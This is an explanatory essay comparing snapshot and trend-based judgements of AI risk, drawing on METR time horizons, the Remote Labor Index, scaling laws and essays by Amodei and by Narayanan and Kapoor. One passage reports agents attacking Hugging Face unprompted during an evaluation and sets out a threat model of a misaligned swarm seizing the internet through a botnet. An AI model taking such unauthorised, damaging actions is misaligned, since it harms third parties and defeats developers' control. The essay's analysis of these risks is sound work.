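# Judging AI risk by capability trends or by current systems

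## What a snapshot and a trend line each measure

People who judge how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is, or may become, mostly start from what AI systems can do, but they rely on different facts about it. A *snapshot judgement* assesses risk from what systems demonstrably do now, including what they still get wrong. A *trend judgement* assesses risk by projecting forward the direction and speed of change in measured capability. So when a model fails at an easy task, one informed observer is reassured, while another, equally well informed, asks how the model of a year ago did.

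In January 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a set of simple prompts that defeated GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. One prompt described two trophies on a table and then added another, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. Marcus concluded that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander gave nine of the failed prompts to an advanced version of GPT-3. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, he counted between five and seven good answers, depending on how strict one is. He also tried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, and scored the newer version at 4.5 out of 6. He advised anyone who dislikes an AI's performance to wait a year or two.

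Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, agreed with much of this. He wrote that the chance of a correct answer on any given example had gone up, at least between GPT-2 and GPT-3. But he saw no reason to think that the newer models had acquired a working model of the world, and he offered to bet that he and his collaborator Ernest Davis could find plenty of failures in the next one within a day. Davis also made a sound objection to the method. Alexander had retested only prompts that the older models got wrong, so he could not have noticed any that an older model got right and a newer one got wrong. These models also answer partly at random, so the older models might have got a few of the failed prompts right on a second try. When Davis compared the two versions of GPT-3 on the full set of questions he and Marcus had used, he found a smaller improvement, and some answers had got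 worse.

### Level and rate

Comparing a model with last year's is therefore useful only if somebody runs both on the same whole test. Researchers build *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare AI systems this way. The Remote Labor Index, developed by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, is a good example because people have read its results in both ways. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, which represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work. An AI agent, meaning a model that works through a task on its own with software tools, attempts each project from start to finish, and human evaluators compare the result with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the headline score, the automation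 rate, as the share of projects on which the evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the human's.

At the launch in late 2025, the best agent reached 2.5%. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* reports the same result as a 97% failure rate. According to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, the number had "barely moved" by mid-2026 and was still under 5%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives newer results from eight months after the launch, with the previous leader at 4.17% and two later Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, at 8.3% and 16.1%.

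Nearly everyone in this debate has the numbers right. A rise from 2.5% to 4.17% is less than two percentage points, which sounds small, but it is also an increase of two-thirds. The best agent scores 16.1%, more than six times the best score at launch, yet it still fails about 84% of the projects.

The *level* of a capability is where it stands on a given date, and the *rate* is how fast it changes. Calculating a rate requires measurements from at least two dates. You can't tell from the rate alone whether the level is high enough to matter. For example, a sixfold rise from one project in a thousand is still only six in a thousand. People who quote the 84% are answering a different question from people who quote the sixfold rise, and a risk assessment probably needs both answers.

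Benchmark scores have a maximum, which particularly affects judgements based on trends. An automation rate, for example, cannot exceed 100%. The rise from 2.5% to 16.1% amounts to about 2.7 doublings in eight months, and three more would exceed 100%, so growth in the rate must slow however fast AI improves. A benchmark reaches *saturation* when systems score so high that it no longer separates them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models and checked by the researchers, gives the example of MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. GPT-3 scored about 44% on it in 2020. By 2024 several models had passed 86%, close to the roughly 90% that human experts score. According to the report, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. *When AI Benchmarks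 Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem systematically. A flat line near the top of a benchmark chart may mean only that the test lacks questions hard enough to show further progress.

The chart can also look flat at the bottom of the scale while agents are improving. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index* describes its launch results as "near the floor". An agent whose work improves from hopeless to almost acceptable can score zero both times, because the client would have refused both deliverables.

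### Doubling times

Some quantities have no such ceiling. One is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Sarma and colleagues report that for the leading models it has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold per year since 2010. It is an input, so it measures effort and expense more directly than ability, but it illustrates the usual way of describing fast growth, which is by *doubling time*: how long a growing quantity takes to double. Fourfold growth per year is a doubling every six months, and sixfold growth is a doubling about every 4.6 months. If a quantity starts at x₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it stands at

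x(t) = x₀ × 2^(t/d)

Charts of such quantities normally have a *logarithmic scale*, on which each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, so the distance from 1 to 2 is the same as the distance from 32 to 64. Steady doubling appears as a straight line, and the steeper the line, the shorter the doubling time. On an ordinary axis, the same data look almost flat for most of the chart and rise sharply at the end. The logarithmic scale makes the growth rate easy to see but differences in level harder to judge, since a 64-fold difference may take up only a few centimetres.

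Suppose an AI system today handles tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and everyone accepts this measurement. The table shows the task lengths that three assumptions about growth imply for the future and for a year ago.

| Assumption | 12 months ago | Today | In 12 months | In 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Doubling every 7 months | 18 minutes | 1 hour | 3.3 hours | 11 hours |
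| Doubling every 4 months | 7.5 minutes | 1 hour | 8 hours | 64 hours |

The "time horizon" used by the research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, and it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If the time horizon is one hour today, it would reach about 11 hours in two years at that rate, or 64 hours if it doubled every four months, a rate chosen here to illustrate a faster trend. Two observers can therefore agree about what the current system can do while one is judging the risk of a system that can do an hour's work and the other is judging one that can do more than a week and a half of full-time work, 64 times as much. Two people who both expect the trend to continue can also differ widely, since a three-month difference in the doubling time produces an almost sixfold difference after two years.

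If last year's system managed 18 minutes on the same tasks, the table's column for the past shows that the no-growth and four-month rows are both wrong about the past year. That result doesn't settle what happens next. Filling in the right-hand columns requires assuming that growth will continue as before, which is *extrapolation*, the extension of a curve beyond the data that produced it. Someone who judges by a snapshot need not believe the no-growth row, since they may decline to fill in those columns at all. But if they base a policy for two years ahead on today's one hour, they are in effect assuming that the figure will still be one hour then.

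A trend judgement includes claims about direction and speed, and someone can be right about the direction but far off on the speed. In 2022 Alexander also bet a reader that image generators would become able to combine several objects as instructed, which they could not yet do. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, they would put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected such faults to go away with "a few months of future research". He had three years to win the bet, which required success on three prompts out of five. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* records the scores: none in June 2022, one in September 2022 (Alexander had declared victory, but outside graders overruled him), two in January 2024, three in December 2024 by his own count, and all five in June 2025. He won the bet, but the progress he had expected within a few months took roughly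 two and a half years.

### From capability to catastrophe

Suppose that the observers came to agree on the 64 hours. They could still disagree about the risk, because capability is only the start of it. Somebody has to put the capability to use, the use has to do harm, and the harm has to grow into a catastrophe before anyone contains it. For a single route to disaster,

P(catastrophe) = P(capability) × P(use) × P(harm) × P(harm becomes catastrophe)

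where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

Some invented numbers show how much estimates of risk can differ even when people agree about the trend. One person is 90% sure that the capability will arrive and gives the later steps 80%, 50% and 20%, for a 7.2% chance of catastrophe. A second person is just as sure about the capability but gives the later steps 50%, 10% and 1%, for a 0.045% chance. A third doubts the trend and gives the capability only 30%, but agrees with the first person about the later steps, for a 2.4% chance. The third person's estimate is more than fifty times the second's, even though the second has more confidence in the trend.

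The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold something like the second position. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute separates the invention of AI methods, the building of products, their adoption by people and firms, and their spread through society, and argues that each stage has its own speed limit. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they call the path from capability to impact a long causal chain. One of their examples is that almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1% of its users were using them on any given day. They expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing fast. Some historical evidence supports this view. Sarma and colleagues, who similarly distinguish between a capability's existence, its deployment and the transformation of society, note that productivity gains across American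 manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity.

The later steps may depend on the first, which weakens this reasoning. Sarma and colleagues point out that very capable systems might speed up their own deployment, which would shorten the gaps. They also note that dangerous capabilities can have consequences before wide deployment, which seems the more serious problem. Millions of people have to change how they work before productivity rises across an economy, but a damaging cyberattack may take only one group with access to the right system. Slow adoption is therefore better evidence about jobs than about misuse, though Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that defenders can also act at every stage.

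### Who reasons in which way

Few people reason only from snapshots or only from trends. Alexander is a very clear example of someone who judges by trends, yet in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* he declined Marcus's bet that the next model would still fail in many ways, because he agreed that it would. Marcus was also extrapolating, since he based his prediction about a model OpenAI had not yet released on what he had seen in its predecessors. He expected the kinds of failure to stay constant, while Alexander expected the number of failures to fall, and both can happen at once. Erdil (2025) offers a third starting point in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, arguing that for tasks current systems cannot do at all, the intrinsic difficulty of the task is a better guide than either the current level of capability or its rate of improvement.

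"Snapshot" is mostly a critic's word, and the people it describes often reject it. Marcus says that his argument never depended on particular prompts, and that what matters is whether the same general kinds of failure keep turning up. In a later reply, *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, he complained that Alexander had portrayed him as claiming that GPT's failures "prove" statistical AI is a dead end. The label "exponential blindness" fits no better. Samuel Hammond, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), applies it to people who keep underestimating AI progress. His example is a group of University of Pennsylvania researchers who argued that growth in the length of tasks AI can do was about to level off. Whatever the merits of their forecast, they were also extrapolating, but from a different curve.

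Narayanan and Kapoor reject the label "AI skeptics" and do not claim that progress will hit a wall. Interest in their essay rose when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025. They responded in AI as Normal Technology that readers won over by the disappointment might not have understood the thesis, since one weak release didn't support it and a breakthrough the next day wouldn't count against it.

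## The case for judging risk by the trend

People who judge risk by the trend mostly agree that one release proves little, whether good or bad, and want to compare systems from different dates. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI systems, made such a comparison when he left Google in 2023. "Look at how it was five years ago and how it is now," he told The New York Times. "Take the difference and propagate it forwards. That's scary."

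Hinton used to think that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even further. He changed his view in 2022, as Google and OpenAI built systems using much larger amounts of data. He still thought those systems were inferior to the human brain in some ways, but his argument was about how long those weaknesses were likely to last.

In a September 2025 blog post, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked on DeepMind's game-playing systems, compared talk of an AI bubble to the first weeks of Covid-19. Many politicians and commentators then treated a global pandemic as a remote possibility, although the growth in cases already pointed to one. He thought people were making the same mistake when they saw an AI system write flawed programs and concluded that it would never write good ones. Extending the trend, he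 expected models to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026.

If Covid cases double every three days, a city with 100 of them has about 102,000 after 30 days, so the early count is a poor guide to the later one. But epidemiologists knew why cases were doubling (each infected person infects several others) and roughly what would stop it, since a virus eventually runs out of people to infect. Nobody has an equally simple explanation of AI progress. The Covid comparison is therefore a better reason not to be reassured by low current capabilities than it is to expect AI capabilities to keep doubling.

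In his "exponential blindness" essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Samuel Hammond compares ChatGPT's launch to the sea drawing back before a tsunami while most people on the beach carried on as before. He thinks that by February 2026 most of them had left the beach, but that many "tsunami optimists" still expected to sit out the wave in a high-rise. The argument has therefore moved from whether AI matters to how large its effects will be and how soon they will come. Hammond believes the length of tasks AI can do is doubling every five to seven months. He also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic released models that stayed on this trend on the same day that the University of Pennsylvania preprint forecast a plateau, and he regards the preprint as effectively debunked. That conclusion is premature, because a couple of new points can rule out that the curve has already flattened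 but can't show where it will.

### Amodei's version

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, developed the argument over several essays in 2026. He has a commercial interest in people believing that AI is advancing fast, although he has lately used that belief to argue for slowing down. In January, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and able to work alone for days or weeks, could be as little as one to two years away, but could also be considerably further off. The key step in his argument, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), is that if the exponential trend continues, AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years. Amodei adds that this continuation is "not certain", but that the trend has a decade-long track record.

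In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, written in June, Amodei recalls that Anthropic could see where the exponential growth in AI capabilities was going, while AI seemed a fairly mundane technology to "those looking only at what AI could do at the time". He disagrees with that group but concedes that nobody knew exactly what form the radical effects would take. This made good policy hard to design in advance, so Anthropic mostly asked for transparency rules.

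In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) combines the trend in capabilities with an observed failure. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, although nobody had asked them to. The damage was minimal. Amodei considers a later swarm that is more capable but equally misaligned, meaning that its aims depart just as far from what its developers intended. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

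In this argument, capabilities improve but misalignment stays the same. Developers might fix the misalignment in the meantime, and Amodei wants to slow capability progress to give them time. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He also thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, the year of Hinton's warning, because researchers couldn't learn much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had then. So people who rely on the same kind of trend can disagree about when to act.

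### Scaling laws

Part of Amodei's confidence comes from *scaling laws*, which are fitted formulas relating a model's prediction error to its size, its data and its training compute. A language model learns by predicting the next fragment of a text, and its error, or *loss*, is a measure of how badly it does so on average. Jared Kaplan, Amodei and colleagues published the best-known early version in 2020, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When neither model size nor data is the bottleneck, their relation between loss L and compute C is approximately

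L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α, with α ≈ 0.05

where C₀ is a constant that the researchers fit to the data. This is a *power law*: multiplying the compute by a given factor always multiplies the loss by another fixed factor. For a tenfold increase that factor is 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11%. A model with a loss of 3.00 would go to 2.67 with ten times the compute, 2.38 with a hundred times and 2.12 with a thousand times. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, which is roughly a million.

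Despite these poor returns, progress has been steady because developers have increased compute exponentially. At the fourfold to sixfold yearly growth that Sarma and colleagues report, compute grows tenfold in about 15 to 20 months, and each tenfold increase lowers the loss by another 11%. If funding for larger training runs ran out, progress from this source could stop even though the scaling law still held. Later versions of the formula also add a floor below which the loss cannot fall, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty.

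The 2020 formula relates compute to prediction error and has no term for any particular skill, so an 11% drop in that error doesn't show whether a model can now find a security flaw or repair a program. Amodei uses "scaling laws" more broadly, to mean that AI systems get predictably better at nearly every cognitive skill researchers can measure as developers add compute and training tasks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he describes the laws as predicting an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities. That claim is stronger than the 2020 formula and needs evidence from models' performance on tasks.

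Glenn K. Lockwood makes a related complaint in a page of notes on his website, *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*. Amodei writes of a "smooth, unyielding increase" behind the ups and downs of public opinion. Lockwood reads this as a reinterpretation of the scaling laws, jagged close up but smooth from a distance, and compares it to the way people reinterpreted Moore's Law so that it would still hold. If supporters can redefine a law whenever it stops holding, its apparent success is weaker evidence than it looks. Anyone extrapolating a trend would do better with a measure whose definition stays fixed.

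### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *time horizon* is the most influential attempt at such a measure. METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. METR is a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, AI researchers and Wall Street investors study its chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or tapering off.

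METR first measures how long its tasks take people, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses estimates.

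AI agents then attempt the same tasks, of which there are more than a hundred, six times each. A program scores the results, and METR's staff look for runs in which an agent cheated the scoring. For each model METR fits a *logistic curve*, an S-shaped curve that turns task length into a probability of success:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of roughly 0.6 for the original tasks, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

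For a model with a one-hour horizon and this average slope, the curve predicts a 77% chance of success on a 15-minute task, 50% on a one-hour task, 23% on a four-hour task and 14% on an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time, is only about 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore more useful to readers who need reliability. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so choosing one over the other affects the level much more than the trend.

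The last step puts all the leading models on one chart, with release date along the bottom and the logarithm of the horizon up the side. METR fits a straight line,

log₂ h = a + b × (release date)

and the doubling time is 1/b. If b is 2 per year, the horizon doubles twice a year. METR chose this form after comparing it with a linear trend and with a hyperbolic one, which would shoot up to infinity at a definite date. The exponential fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than either. METR also considered a curve that flattens, but it had seen no slowdown, and without one small changes in the data produce wildly different ceilings.

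The result is easy to misread. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. METR wants tasks whose later steps depend on earlier ones, such as debugging a complex system where every repair exposes a new fault.

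### The series and its doubling times

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, according to its note on the correction. A month later, Timothy B. Lee (2026) listed the main values in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The table adds an older value from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the peer-reviewed version of METR's original paper, and a newer one from Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

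| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | March 2026 correction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | After | Lee |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | After | Lee |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes | Before (original task set) | *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | After | Lee |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours | After | Lee |
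| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | After | Lee |
| Claude Mythos Preview | On METR's chart from May 2026 | roughly 16 hours | After | Faster, Please! |

Estimates for individual models can change considerably. METR's estimate for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes on its original task set, 3 hours 34 minutes on the larger set it introduced in January 2026, and about three hours after the correction. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's confidence interval runs from 5 hours to 66 hours. The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the results gave little evidence of where its ability ends. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the Mythos value should be read as being at the edge of what the test can measure.

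The growth trend is less uncertain than the latest measurement. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling every 4.7 months on average. The interval for Opus 4.6 is very wide, from 5 to 66 hours, but the doubling time would be 5.6 months at the low end and 3.5 months at the high end. Even the slower rate is faster than the seven-month doubling that METR first reported for 2019 to 2025.

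The choice of start date matters about as much. METR's January 2026 release, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gave a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. These figures predate the correction, but the correction doesn't change them much, since a 20% cut is about a third of one doubling, or one month of progress at the fastest rate. The next table shows when each rate would bring the horizon from 12 hours in February 2026 to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work.

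| Line fitted from | Doubling time (before the correction) | 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | early 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | mid-2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | early 2027 |

Starting the trend in 2019 gives more data but includes models that worked very differently from today's. Leaving those models out by starting in 2024 gives fewer data points, so each noisy one counts for more. Whether growth has accelerated is a separate dispute, but anyone who quotes only one of these doubling times has taken a side in it.

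Hinton's advice can be applied to the same numbers in two ways. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon went from 4 minutes to 12 hours. By early 2029, adding the same difference again gives about 24 hours, while multiplying by the same factor again gives 2,160 hours, a little over a working year. Hinton didn't specify which he meant, and most of what is frightening about the chart depends on multiplication. The main reason to prefer multiplication is METR's comparison of curves, which found that the past data fit constant multiplication far better than constant addition.

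### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's series covers mostly software work, and its tasks are running out. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives each model a single score computed from its results on many benchmarks. A plain average wouldn't work, because developers test different models on different benchmarks and an easy benchmark would flatter whoever took it. Epoch instead estimates how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is at the same time, with a curve of this kind:

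score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The procedure estimates these values by fitting them to all the known scores at once. This is like rating chess players who have never met by their results against common opponents. GPT-4 and a 2026 model may share no informative test, but models released between them link the two, and harder benchmarks can replace easier ones as those saturate.

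METR's curve has the same form, with the logarithm of a model's horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of human working time in place of difficulty. But METR measures difficulty by timing people, while Epoch infers it from models' scores. METR's result is therefore in hours, which people understand, whereas the ECI's unit is arbitrary. Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so a model with 150 points can't be called 15% better than one with 130, and a doubling time for the ECI would be meaningless.

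Rates of change are still meaningful. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts GPT-4 at 125.8 in March 2023, o1 at 142.3 in December 2024 and GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025. Epoch's page on GPT-6 Astra puts that model at 167 in September 2026. The frontier gained about 9 points a year between GPT-4 and o1, and about 16 a year between GPT-5 and Astra. Epoch's own estimate, which uses more models, is about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The gain in the 13 months after GPT-5 was almost as large as the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

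Because the two measures agree, the trend is less likely to be a quirk of METR's hundred or so tasks. But the measures aren't fully independent. Both use tasks with clear instructions and definite scoring, so if AI improves faster at such tasks than at others, both will overstate general progress.

### What the argument needs

A straight trend line supports a risk assessment only if the quantity it plots tracks something that matters. METR measures tasks by how long they take people, and it has some evidence that this measure does. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that current models succeeded on almost all tasks that took people under four minutes, but on fewer than 10% of those that took more than about four hours. The time a task takes people clearly reflects something that also makes it hard for AI. When METR looked at other fields, its main analysis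 left out any benchmark where, for most models, doubling the task length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. In the remaining domains, it found similar exponential growth from very different starting levels. METR also stresses that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and by November 2026 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was warning that capabilities had become harder to measure.

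The argument also depends on whatever drives the trend continuing to operate. Moore's Law is an encouraging precedent. The density of components on computer chips kept doubling for more than 50 years, far longer than anyone could have justified predicting from the engineering of the 1960s. For AI, the known causes include more compute, more data and better training methods. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes AI's ability to complete longer tasks mainly to greater reliability and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. These describe what improved but don't explain why it improved at such a regular pace, and without an explanation nobody can be sure what would interrupt the trend.

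The cause of capability growth appears to be changing. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR investigated Anthropic's internal work in late 2026 and found that scores on the company's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. This is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) was proposing legal speed limits to prevent its full form.

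This is a problem for Amodei's position, and his critics could press it harder. A long, regular trend is good evidence about the near future only if the process that produced it is still at work. If AI has begun to build AI, we can no longer use the decade of scaling laws he cites to predict how fast AI will progress. Progress might be faster, as he fears, or the new process might run into limits that the old one never met. His September warning would then rest mainly on a theory about feedback and a few months of data, and the straight trend lines would support it less than they seem to.

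A trend is more likely to hold over a short forecast period. In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a crude rule for estimating how long a process will continue when only its age is known. If it has lasted T years, the chance that it lasts another y years is T / (T + y). METR's series began in 2019 and was about seven years old in 2026, so under this rule it has an 88% chance of lasting one more year, 78% for two years and 50% for another seven. Knowledge of chip supplies or budgets would justify adjusting these numbers, but they show why a trend judgement about next year deserves more trust than one about the 2030s.

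Picking the wrong rate also matters less over a short period. The 89-day and 196-day doubling times give horizons that differ by a factor of 2.2 after six months, 4.7 after a year and about 100 after three years. Over Amodei's 6 to 12 months, the different fits still roughly agree about task length. But they don't measure how long a time horizon a swarm would need to take over the internet, so that part of his estimate has to come from knowledge of cyberattacks and defences.

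## The case for judging risk by what systems do now

Anyone with access to a current AI system can test what it does today, but nobody can test Amodei's estimate of what a more capable swarm could do to the internet until such a swarm exists. That difference matters a great deal to the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio, who describes himself in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025) as someone who looks at "technical capabilities and real-world applications" rather than at uses people imagine for the future. Much of his art explores AI glitches, and the systems he encounters in that work are fragile. He sees only flimsy evidence for a path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. Since only imagination limits speculation, he wants anyone anticipating harms to work out first which ones are most likely.

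### What anyone can check

Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument more precise in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, using the asteroid YR4 as an example. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether it was on course to hit was already fixed, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk *speculative* when the true risk may be zero and more research could show whether it is. They count catastrophic misalignment as speculative. They exclude nuclear war because no observation made now would settle whether one will happen. They add that forecasters have no record of similar events and no precise model for estimating the probability of AI catastrophe, so their estimates differ by orders of magnitude.

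The AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The group also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research and soon far exceeds human ability. It doubts that the risk of nuclear war is any easier to estimate. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and forecasters argue about base rates there too. The group mainly objects that people who call a risk too uncertain to estimate often then act as though it were zero.

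I think the asteroid example supports the reply. When astronomers faced a 2% chance of impact, they took more measurements instead of dismissing the risk as speculative. Narayanan and Kapoor want something similar for AI, and they plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for testing AI agents, into an early warning system. But the example is a reason to investigate a speculative risk further, and it doesn't support ranking that risk last in the meantime.

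A check of current systems can also go out of date quickly, or be too narrow to begin with. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (July 2025) argued that AI firms were not very close to building anything that could threaten humanity. It said language models "show no signs of the exponential improvements characteristic of 2022 and 2023", partly because OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had brought only a modest improvement. But METR's time horizon had more than doubled between o1 in December 2024 and o3 in April 2025, so the claim was already doubtful when it was published, and the steep growth continued into 2026.

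The same article found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of a human technician, and concluded that there was plenty of time to solve alignment. By late 2026, METR was attributing most of the recent acceleration in capabilities at Anthropic to AI itself. The statement about agents may have been accurate in mid-2025, but the claim that there was plenty of time was a forecast, and nobody can check a forecast by testing current agents.

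### The first-step fallacy

Another Brookings argument has held up better. People who warn about exponential growth often describe a chessboard with one grain of rice on the first square, two on the next and about nine quintillion on the last, or a lake that looks empty for decades and then fills in a few years. The doubling continues in these stories by assumption, and nothing guarantees that it will continue in AI.

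This argument dates back to at least the 1960s, when the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel accused AI researchers of treating a limited early success as the first step towards solving the whole problem. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a prominent early critic of the field, took up this *first-step fallacy* and compared it to climbing a hill and assuming that carrying on will lead to the sky. He thought it makes no sense to speak of progress towards a goal that doesn't lie on the path at all.

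This argument is compatible with METR's measurements. The growth since GPT-4 is real progress on METR's tasks. The fallacy would be to conclude that the same path leads to a system that can do any job. Narayanan and Kapoor describe general-purpose computing as a ladder on which each rung lets people do more tasks with less programming. In *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, published in Understanding AI, Timothy B. Lee summarises their book *AI Snake Oil* and reports their view that nobody knows how many rungs are left.

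Self-driving cars are their favourite example. By the late 2010s many companies had prototypes with basic driving skills. Progress then slowed, because developers could discover rare, awkward situations only by driving on real streets, and Waymo needed more than a decade to launch its first driverless taxi service, in Phoenix. But the prototypes did eventually lead to driverless taxis, so anyone who had cited the first-step fallacy against them would have been right to doubt only the schedule.

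The argument does little more than identify a gap in an inference. Someone still has to show that there is an obstacle in that gap, and whether language models lack some necessary ingredient is a separate dispute. The argument also works better against claims about AGI than against claims about particular dangers. An AI system would have to be fairly capable to break into a power company, but it wouldn't have to be AGI.

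Dreyfus sometimes mistook a present obstacle for a lasting one. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, ridiculed him for saying in 1967 that a computer-controlled arm couldn't reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Robots now play ping-pong, though Papert was a hostile reader and presumably picked the most embarrassing example.

### From methods to adaptation

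Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's harms and benefits depend on which systems people deploy, what they permit those systems to do and which institutions surround them, and that all of these change more slowly than models do. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also count as "normal", and mostly avoid claims about what AI will never do. The stages and examples below come from Narayanan's slides in *AI as Normal Technology*, and the brakes come from the pair's essays.

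| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Cost, hardware, researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Applications | An AI code editor | Unreliability, and knowledge that organisations never wrote down |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | The time people need to learn and to change habits |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation of software | Changes to the structure of firms, to law and to social norms |

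In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor find that AI is adopted very slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

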